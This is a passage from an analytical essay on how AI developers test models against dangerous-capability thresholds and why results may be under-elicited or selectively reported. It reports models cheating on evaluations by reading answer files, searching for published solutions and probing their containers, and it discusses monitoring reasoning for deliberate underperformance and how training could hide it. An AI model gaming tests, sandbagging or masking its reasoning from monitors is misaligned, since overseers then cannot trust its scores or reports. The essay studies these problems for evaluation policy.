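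The effect is smaller for GPT-5.4. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives METR's estimate as about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. Smith puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was either slightly ahead or far behind, depending on the scoring rule. The article is largely AI-generated, so its figures deserve some caution.

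METR usually marks a cheating attempt as a failure, which is sensible when the trick would not work outside the test. For example, real companies do not keep a file of correct answers beside the software they want fixed. But a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours is probably too low for a model that cheats often. Counting every cheat as a success would probably give a figure that is too high, because it assumes the model could always have solved the task honestly. The cleanest solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, though this takes time and the model may find another loophole.

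Models cheat often enough in security tests to change a verdict. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions, reading answer files in the test's infrastructure and probing the software containers they were running in. If a developer had set a cut-off of 35%, the average model would have fallen below it only after someone read the transcripts and excluded the passes that involved cheating.

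Here removing the cheats makes the score more accurate, and it also helps the developer get a below-threshold finding. The developer has some freedom in deciding what counts as cheating. Reading an answer file is plainly cheating. Searching the web for a published solution spoils a test of original problem-solving, but an attacker would do the same, so a test of what attackers could achieve might reasonably allow it. A developer can avoid much of the argument by publishing the scores with and without the cheats, along with its definition of cheating.

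Instructions to the model also affect how often it cheats. Kouremetis tried two stricter prompts, the harsher of which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. METR believes the wording of its prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Two testers who use the same tasks and scoring rule could thus get different results because one wrote a stricter prompt.

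Less visible decisions also affect the number. METR takes the human time for most tasks from people who finished them and ignores those who tried and failed. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, which would turn 11 hours into about 14 to 16. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Trends in this measure are therefore more robust than its absolute values, which is a problem for capability thresholds set at a fixed number of hours.

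### What score would have changed the developer's mind?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in June 2025 was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not explain how they concluded from their published scores that their models were safe enough. They also did not say what score would have led them to a different conclusion.

OpenAI's o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, but did not explain what still kept o3 below that level. OpenAI also said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, but OpenAI never said how many would be sufficient.

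Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. Under that wording, a model that helped most of the time would still be below the threshold. The published evidence was six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had solved two of four network-hacking challenges, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. For three simulated networks, it said only that Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. It then said it had ruled out dangerous cyber abilities. Readers had no way to check the companies' reasoning, though this doesn't prove that their verdicts were wrong. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its verdict was right.

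Even a published cut-off can be uninformative. In one of Anthropic's trials for Opus 4, participants worked on a plan for acquiring biological weapons, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's cut-off for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, which Ho and Berg point out would require a score of 125%. No model could have reached that unless the scoring scale went above 100%, and Anthropic did not specify whether it did. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution, and Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified.

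Companies have a good reason to keep some details private, because a full description of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. The danger in publishing the range of a score or the reason for a cut-off is harder to see.

The complaint applies less to OpenAI now that it has published its cut-offs for the Critical level in biology. Readers can see how much better GPT-6 Astra would have had to do on each test. They can also disagree with the cut-offs, which was impossible when OpenAI wrote only that a model had not sufficiently succeeded.

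Cut-offs for individual tests don't settle the verdict when results are mixed, because someone still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent. A developer would find it below the threshold 59% of the time if it required four passes, but only 0.2% of the time if it required one. Astra missed all four cut-offs for Critical, so either rule would have put it below that level. It beat only three of the four for High, so OpenAI could have declared it below High by requiring all four.

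Anthropic instead makes an overall assessment of risk, so a single flawed test is less likely to decide the verdict. But when a verdict rests on many pieces of evidence and no fixed rule for combining them, an outsider can rarely say which result would have reversed it. Stein-Perlman's question is therefore harder to answer for a finding like the one on Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons.

Developers may also keep some of the evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence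 had several plausible interpretations. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled the question, but it would have let others form their own view.

### Before or after safeguards

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, or both. Reporting only one set of results can hide a problem that the other would reveal.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with four older models. They measured each model's knowledge with questions on hazardous chemistry mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

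| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

The first column alone would make o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying. The second column alone would make o1 look no more worrying than Gemini, although o1 scored much higher on knowledge and would be more dangerous if someone got past its safeguards or stole its weights. GPT-4o stands out only when both columns are reported. Bowen and colleagues did not have access to versions without safeguards, so their knowledge scores are a rough substitute for testing those versions, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

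They also compared what the companies had published. OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with safeguards and from versions that rarely refused. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but it gave no results for the versions with safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Meta stated that it had not detected a meaningful benefit to malicious users from Llama 3.1, but gave little evidence for this, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since improved their reporting by publishing results from helpful-only models, which a below-threshold finding needs.

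### Reporting one run out of several

Scores vary from run to run because models' wording is partly random. Suppose a model's true average is 52, just above a test's cut-off of 50, and its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. That is about the variation one would expect on a 150-question test if the model had an even chance of getting each question right.

The cut-off of 50 is half a standard deviation below the model's average, so a single run falls below it 31% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance that all five scores are above the cut-off is 0.69⁵, or about 0.16. At least one score therefore falls below 50 in 84% of cases, and a developer that reported only its lowest score would usually report a below-threshold result. The lowest score would average about 47.

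The next table repeats the calculation for more capable models.

| True average | One run is below 50 | Lowest of five runs is below 50 | Average of five runs is below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 31% | 84% | 13% |
| 54 | 16% | 58% | 1% |
| 56 | 7% | 29% | less than 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.6% | 3% | less than 0.1% |

Picking the lowest run can make a model slightly above the cut-off appear to be below it, but rarely does so for a model far above it. Averaging all five runs makes a mistaken finding much less likely than relying on one. The calculation covers only random variation. A developer can find a low score more easily if it also chooses among prompts, harnesses and training snapshots, because their true average scores differ.

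This can happen without dishonesty, through steps that each sound careful. Suppose the testing staff accept any score below 50, but treat a score above 50 as suspicious, look for a fault and run the test once more. The same model, whose true average is 52, would then end up below the cut-off 52% of the time instead of 31%. To avoid the bias, the staff would have to check low scores as thoroughly as high ones.

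Testers need to discard some runs. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, and it often has to restart some of them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Someone has to decide which runs are faulty, preferably without knowing how the decision will affect the result. METR has several people review the runs it flags for possible cheating, and it makes its raw data available, so others can at least see which runs it kept.

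A developer can also have an innocent reason for testing a different version of the model from the one it releases. METR's process takes at least one or two weeks, and a developer still training its model may have to submit a snapshot that is not quite final. If later training makes the model more capable, the finding describes a weaker model than the one customers get. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR the final version, along with one that lacked the usual safeguards.

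Selective reporting is well documented where developers want high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. Some developers could enter several private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest-scoring one would still have scored about two standard deviations above their average by chance. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study.

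There appears to be no documented case of a developer running a dangerous-capability test several times and publishing only the low scores to stay below a safety threshold. Stein-Perlman looked for bad practice at three leading companies and found poor elicitation and missing explanations, but lists no such case. Ho and Berg say companies could have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities in biology, but give no example of a company hiding a high score.

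This is only weak evidence that developers do not discard runs. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions because they appeared on a public website, but outsiders have no such record of a developer's internal runs. Google DeepMind has published run counts for some of its AI research tests, but a run count can reveal a discarded run only if the developer committed to the number beforehand.

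## Do developers have reason to under-elicit near a threshold?

A developer usually loses money when it finds that its model has crossed a capability threshold. It may have to delay the release while it builds safeguards, spend more on protecting the weights, and turn away some customers. Delay is probably the most worrying of these for a company in a race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who hold a model back for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors, while many of the possible harms fall on third parties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI companies see falling behind as a more pressing threat to their survival than liability for a rare disaster. Many of them are start-ups with enormous losses, so they may not have long to catch up.

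A developer can avoid extra safety work by testing less thoroughly. Ho and Berg suggest that companies may have reason to test too little for biological risks, because a worrying result would create such work. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards.

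### An illustrative model

The size of this incentive is easier to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a developer's ordinary tests have found no crossing. A further round of elicitation would cost 1 (perhaps a million dollars) and would have a 0.3 chance of revealing that the model has crossed the threshold. A crossing would cost the developer 20 in delay, security and lost sales. The expected cost of the extra round is

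1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7

Only 1 of the 7 is the cost of the work itself. The other 6 comes from what the developer might find out, so a developer that counted only these costs would skip the extra round even if someone else paid for it.

Suppose a regulator can impose a penalty of 50 on a developer that skips the round. If the chance of detection is d, the expected penalty is 50d, and the developer will do the round only if 50d is more than 7, which requires a chance of detection above 14%. If the regulator audits one release in three, each audit must have a more than 42% chance of uncovering a skipped round. A penalty of 5 would not be enough even if detection were certain.

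The developer may also bear some of the harm that follows, or care about it. Suppose that releasing a model above the threshold without the stronger safeguards would cause an average harm of 100, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. Society as a whole then gains 0.3 × (100 − 20) − 1 = 23 from the extra round, although the developer loses 7. The next table shows how the developer's decision changes with the share of the harm it takes into account, whether because of lawsuits or its managers' consciences.

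| Share of the harm the developer counts | Net cost to it of the extra round | Chance of detection needed, with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 14% |
| 10% | 4 | 8% |
| 20% | 1 | 2% |
| 24% or more | below 0 | none |

If a catastrophe would cause an average harm of 1,000, a developer that counted 2.4% of that harm as its own loss would test even without the threat of a penalty. Lawsuits may not make a developer count even that much, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Concern for the victims isn't limited by what the company owns, but it is harder for a regulator to rely on.

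The 0.3 depends on how close the AI model is to the threshold. Suppose the cut-off on a test is 50, thorough elicitation raises the average score by 6 points, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4. The last column of this table gives the developer's expected cost of choosing thorough over ordinary testing, using the same costs of 1 and 20.

| Average score, ordinary testing | Average score, thorough testing | Chance that ordinary testing finds a crossing | Chance that thorough testing does | Expected cost to the developer |
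|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 40 | below 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.1 |
| 42 | 48 | 2% | 31% | 6.7 |
| 47 | 53 | 23% | 77% | 11.9 |
| 54 | 60 | 84% | 99% | 4.0 |
| 60 | 66 | 99% | above 99.9% | 1.1 |

A developer has the most incentive to under-elicit when a model's score on ordinary tests falls just below the threshold. If the model is far below it, thorough testing is unlikely to show that the model has crossed, so the developer loses little by doing it. Ordinary testing will already reveal a model that is far above. Unfortunately, a regulator would also learn the most from a better test when the score is just below the threshold.

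The cost of a crossing also differs between thresholds. A developer that can keep selling its model with added filters might put that cost at 2 instead of 20, and the extra round in the first example would then cost it only 1.6. If a crossing would prevent the release, the cost of crossing could be far above 20.

### Under-testing that nobody intended

Deliberate under-elicitation means picking a weak harness or a small budget to keep the score down. Whoever does this must at least suspect that a better test would show that the model crosses the threshold. But a developer can get the same low score without anyone intending it.

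No team can try every prompt and tool, so testers must decide when the score has settled, and they may decide sooner if the model is below the threshold. A fixed release date can also cut testing short, because testing comes late in development and loses time to earlier delays. Staff who hope for a low score can bias the results further if they check high scores for faults more thoroughly than low ones.

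Commercial incentives can also work through these routes. An executive who would never order a weak test may still refuse to delay a launch to run a better one.

The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. The threat of a penalty could deter a manager who is considering skipping a test, but it would do little to change the behavior of a team that honestly believes it has done enough. A minimum testing period would help with haste. Early stopping and hopeful interpretation call for rules, written before the results arrive, on when to stop and which runs to discard. The motive makes little difference to someone deciding how far to trust the score, because the score is too low in every case.

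### Should a regulator treat silence as bad news?

A regulator that knows about these incentives can try to allow for them. In 1981 two economists showed how a suspicious audience can get the truth from a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many, and buyers can count them after the sale. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller can't do better than to state the exact number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again,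 so a law against lying might be enough without one that requires disclosure.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of his data. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is unfavourable, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing it. If the buyer can take in only a few of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Milgrom suggests that such models also apply to regulated firms and their regulators.

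A regulator could read a system card in the same way. If the card gave no results for a helpful-only model, the regulator would assume the results were bad, so any developer with reassuring results would hurry to publish them.

This works only if the regulator knows what the developer has to disclose. A seller with a box of apples always has a number to disclose, but a developer that never tested its model with a large token budget has no result to withhold. Milgrom says his proof assumes that the buyer can detect concealment. He suggests studying the case where nobody can verify how much data the seller has, but does not do so himself.

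The regulator could publish a list of required tests and settings, so that a developer's silence about a listed test would be informative. This is more workable than treating every missing test as harshly as a hidden bad result. No developer could try every combination of prompts, harnesses and budgets, so that rule would condemn every developer equally.

### How much should private tests persuade anyone?

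*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models someone who wants to persuade a decision maker and can privately run as many experiments as they like. Each experiment costs something and can give the wrong answer. The person can hide unfavourable results, but cannot fake a result or prove that an experiment never took place.

To illustrate their argument, suppose a test is right 80% of the time and a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold. If the regulator knows that the developer ran the test once and got a low score, the model is 80% likely to be below the threshold. Now suppose the developer would have run the test up to five times and reported the first low score. It would almost certainly get one if the model were below, but also 67% of the time if the model were above. Given a low score, the model is now only 60% likely to be below.

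The regulator can respond by requiring more low scores. If it requires three and the developer makes at most five attempts, the probability rises to 94%. But if the developer will make up to twenty attempts, the probability falls to 56%.

Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that requiring a larger number of favourable results can screen out someone with a bad case, who finds them harder to collect and eventually gives up. The more this person has at stake, or the cheaper the experiments, the more results the decision maker must require. If the decision maker can look at only a limited number and the stakes are too high, no evidence will be persuasive. AI developers are close to that position, because a single run on AISI's cyber tasks cost about $10 on average, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a major release. The model assumes that the accuracy of each experiment is fixed, but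 a developer can also weaken the test itself.

*Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that results picked by an interested party can be better for the person judging them than results picked at random. Whether selection helps or harms that person depends on how the random errors are distributed, and it helps when they are normally distributed.

With the standard deviation of 4 used above, the lowest of five runs will be about 4.7 points below the model's true average, and it will vary with a standard deviation of about 2.7 instead of 4. A regulator that knows it has the lowest of five can lower the cut-off by 4.7 points and make fewer mistakes than it would with one randomly chosen run. It would make even fewer if it had all five results.

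However, the regulator needs to know that there were five. In a 2018 version of their paper, the three economists add that uncertainty about the number of hidden results tends to hurt the evaluator. They also describe a case in which the evaluator expects selection and discounts the results accordingly, so the researcher pays for extra experiments and gains nothing. Such a researcher would be better off with a way to promise not to select.

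These models assume that the person judging the evidence discounts it correctly. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment based on an earlier model by the same economists. Participants playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate. A regulator may therefore be too trusting even when it knows that developers can choose what to report.

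Announcing a test in advance solves only part of the problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models someone who publicly commits to one experiment, reports its result, and can then run others in private. If the audience knows the maximum number of further experiments, the person can prove that nothing is hidden by running that many uninformative experiments and disclosing them all. If the audience is unsure of the maximum, its suspicion can leave the person worse off than if they had made a binding promise to stop. An honest developer can therefore benefit from a complete log of its test runs that outsiders can verify.

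### Which rules would make testing worthwhile?

A law that requires developers to report every crossing they find can discourage them from looking. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) compares firms that must disclose what they know about a product's dangers with firms that may keep quiet. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of what the firms know, but firms find out more when they can stay silent about bad news, so voluntary disclosure could be better for society overall. In the illustrative model, a developer that had to report a crossing and act on it would face the full 7, while one that could keep the crossing to itself would risk only the cost of the test, which is 1, and might learn something useful.

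A duty to report therefore needs a duty to test as well. Polinsky and Shavell find one exception, under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. The firm pays for the harm under either rule, so it has no reason to stay ignorant of the danger.

Legal advice may give developers another reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, since a court may later order them to hand over the documents. A high score on a weapons test is such a record, so running the test and hiding the result could be riskier for a developer than never running it. The paper proposes making documentation compulsory and having outsiders scrutinise it, so that developers can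 no longer protect themselves by keeping no records.

The burden of proof may matter even more. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and an evaluator that decides whether to approve the product, such as a new medicine. The company does the wrong amount of research even though all results are public. If it can make only a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. After discouraging results, it gives up earlier than would be best for society, because it pays for all the research but gets only part of the benefit. A stricter standard can make the company give up even sooner, so an evaluator that can commit to a standard beforehand does best with one somewhat more lenient than it would otherwise apply.

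A drug company that gives up on its research cannot sell the drug, so stopping early leads to too much caution. But an AI developer that relies on a below-threshold finding can release its model if it stops testing before it finds that the model crosses the threshold, so in its case stopping early leads to too little caution.

Reversing the burden of proof would also reverse the incentive in the illustrative model. Suppose the developer had to adopt the stronger safeguards, at a cost of 20, unless the extra round of testing found no crossing. The round would still cost 1, but it would now have a 0.7 chance of saving 20, for an expected net gain of 13. The developer would then want to run the test, but would also want it to be easy to pass, so the regulator would still need to judge whether the elicitation was adequate.

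Outside review can strengthen the incentive to test carefully, but only if reviewers are willing to disagree. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) models an analyst whose effort nobody can observe and reviewers who may change the analyst's report. One way to encourage effort is to reward the analyst whenever the final report agrees with the first. Suppose careful work makes the first report right 90% of the time instead of 60%, and reviewers leave a correct report alone 95% of the time. Careful work then raises the chance of agreement by 1.5 percentage points if reviewers fix 10% of wrong reports, and by 16.5 points if they fix 60%. Under this reward, a developer whose reviewers approve nearly everything gains very little by testing more carefully.

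Most of this theory comes from research on sales, medicine and academic publishing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says there is a lot of room for game-theoretic models of AI evaluations, and suggests starting from the existing economics of monitoring and testing. Some recent models of AI address related questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. Weak safety rules imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rules would. The model concerns investment in safety, so it applies to testing effort only by analogy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which a regulator can ask for voluntary pledges, require safety reports, order audits before release, or impose fines. In terms of the illustrative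 model, audits raise the chance of detection and fines raise the penalty.

### What pushes developers to test properly?

Developers release new models every few months and need customers and governments to keep believing them. Grossman leaves such repeated dealings out of his analysis to make it as favorable to concealment as possible. A developer that understates a model's abilities may also be caught soon after release, when outsiders can test the model themselves. This risk is greatest in cybersecurity, where many people have the skills to test a model and success is easy to demonstrate. It is smaller in biology, because few people can run good tests and the released model may refuse to answer their questions.

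Developers also like to advertise what their models can do. A company that sells coding tools has little reason to hide that its model is excellent at finding flaws in software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had given the model its highest rating, Critical, in cybersecurity. A reputation for accelerating AI research may attract investors. No company would want to advertise help with biological weapons, though drug companies would pay for some closely related skills. The incentive to understate capabilities is therefore probably stronger in biology than in cybersecurity or AI research.

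Staff can object, resign or talk to outsiders, which raises the chance of detection in the illustrative model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a July 2024 Washington Post story in which employees said that OpenAI had failed the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. If eight people know that their company skipped a test on purpose, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 15%, just above the 14% needed. But colleagues' decisions are not really independent, and staff have nothing to report if the testing merely stopped a little early.

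Developers have adopted costly safeguards without confirming that a model had crossed a threshold, which is the best evidence against explaining their behavior by self-interest alone. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and similar weapons, and then use them. It had not established that Opus 4 was such a model. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg). OpenAI also treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution. A developer determined to stay below the threshold could have used the same uncertainty to justify not adding safeguards.

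These decisions show that developers do not always act on the incentive to under-elicit, but they are weaker evidence about thresholds where a crossing would harm the developer more. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4 with the protections in place, and it did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4. A company that markets itself as careful also benefits from a public act of caution in a way that a competitor with a different image might not.

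A policy of adopting safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability also changes the incentive to under-elicit. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, as in the reversed version of the model, so weak testing helps the developer only if someone accepts it as strong. Developers currently apply such policies to themselves and decide when the testing has been strong enough.

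### Is there evidence of intent?

Published scores can show that a developer under-elicited its model, but rarely why. Some of the clearest cases look more careless than deliberate. Meta gained little from using weak cyber tests, which Google's Project Zero later improved on, because its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities anyway. Google DeepMind itself recalculated its low score on AI research.

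In a more ambiguous case, Ho and Berg noticed that OpenAI's section on biological risk for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than the sections for its previous models, although OpenAI thought its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. OpenAI may have been short of time, wanted to keep hazardous details private, or been reluctant to draw attention to a close call, and the section's length doesn't show which.

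Proof of intent would have to come from inside a company. It might be a message in which a manager rejects a better harness because the score would rise, a log of a promising run that someone cancelled, or testimony from the staff involved. There are precedents in the drug industry. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the US regulator. Only 40.9% of the trials met the one-year deadline. Disorganisation could explain that figure. But legal filings later revealed that GSK had concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

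## What have outside reviewers found when they examined a developer's methods?

Outsiders have occasionally seen enough of a developer's unpublished work to judge how it tested its models. METR has published several such reviews. It has usually agreed with the developer that the risk was low, but has also found gaps in the developer's evidence for that conclusion.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

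Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight gpt-oss models, in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to test whether a malicious user could raise its capability to High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained one version on web browsing and expert biological data and another on hacking challenges.

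OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for a methodology review, in which outsiders check how a developer tested a model without repeating the tests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it chose a review because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments, so independent tests would probably not have reached the worst case. This is plausible for the fine-tuning, but much less so for the tests that came after it. SecureBio tested a fine-tuned version and found it generally stronger than an ordinary copy of DeepSeek's R1 and weaker than OpenAI's o3. A developer can therefore do the expensive training itself and still let outsiders test the result.

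METR published its account of the review in October 2025. OpenAI had given the reviewers an early draft of its paper on the method, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts. The draft results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, an existing model, because OpenAI didn't run the experiments on gpt-oss-120b until after it received the reviewers' recommendations. The reviewers could also question OpenAI's researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour.

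OpenAI limited what outside reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. These limits would have excluded most laboratory studies with human participants. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that might heavily retrain the model for its own purposes and publish the result.

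METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. It later counted how many OpenAI had implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

These add up to 8 of 17, while METR reports that OpenAI counted 9. OpenAI may have included the sixth urgent request, which METR considered partly addressed. According to OpenAI's card, the company acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers combined, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones.

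OpenAI accepted most of METR's advice on elicitation but only a third of its suggestions for new tests. The substantial changes included adding training data in which o3 had inserted errors into laboratory protocols and starting to separate refusals from other failures. METR was sometimes generous in judging whether OpenAI had followed its advice. It had asked for plots of how scores rose with more computing at test time, in both biology and cybersecurity, and it counted this as done although it found such plots for only one test in the published paper.

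OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned version came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, but no model tested could complete any of five simulated attacks on networks. The biology results were closer to the High threshold.

### Why did one biology test carry so much weight?

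OpenAI's o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on all four of the company's biology tests except ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench that uses laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. METR made several recommendations about ProtocolQA because it reasoned that performance on this test might determine whether a model counted as High.

OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers. Each question describes a flawed procedure and the result of following it, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates also took the test. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, so it corrected the faults and retested every model. All of them, including o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, scored below both expert results.

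One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying no other test gave the same signal. That is a reasonable argument, though it also suited OpenAI to keep a test its models were failing. OpenAI also added another test, TroubleshootingBench, based on 52 procedures that scientists had used and that are not available online. All the models scored below its cut-off of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, which supports the below-threshold finding.

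Whether a model passes can also depend on which expert baseline the developer uses as the cut-off. On a multiple-choice test of unwritten laboratory know-how, every model beat the expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

### What counts as High?

METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, with a justification. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". Including safeguards is odd, because the classification is meant to determine which safeguards a model needs.

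METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or its procedure for registering them.

The two answers are compatible, because a company can write down cut-offs in advance and still treat them as one input among several. But outsiders can't tell whether the company moved a cut-off after seeing the score unless one of them holds a dated copy of the original. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and leave them unchanged from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests showing any updates to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

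Readers learned only in October that the reviewers for gpt-oss-120b had not seen the criteria. By then, the weights had been impossible to recall for more than a month. OpenAI did publish cut-offs for the later GPT-6 Astra.

### Facts that only the company can supply

METR ran its own tests on GPT-5 in August 2025, but test results can mislead someone who doesn't know how OpenAI trained the model. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts its conclusions depended on. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements of the model's capabilities and in its monitoring results.

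METR used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, and partly on that basis judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This evidence would have been much weaker if OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, which METR could not have ruled out just by reading the reasoning.

METR used a similar checklist with Anthropic, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It then asked how far training might have affected the model's reasoning, how much one model's effective compute exceeded another's, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

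A checklist helps only if the company answers truthfully, and the public can rarely judge the answers. Sato, a METR author, explained that the published GPT-5 report omitted some details and specific wording of the checklist. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers either. Still, a written answer to a precise question is more useful than no answer, because a former employee or a court could later show that it was false.

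The Anthropic review also discussed elicitation. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks with a very expensive harness, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 samples, and noted that Anthropic's system card had no results from anything like that. METR did not think such a harness would make Opus 4 dangerous, and it agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. METR's drafts also gave Anthropic a chance to improve its report before publication. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues and the final one listed 12, a few of them new.

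### A verdict based on 16 employees

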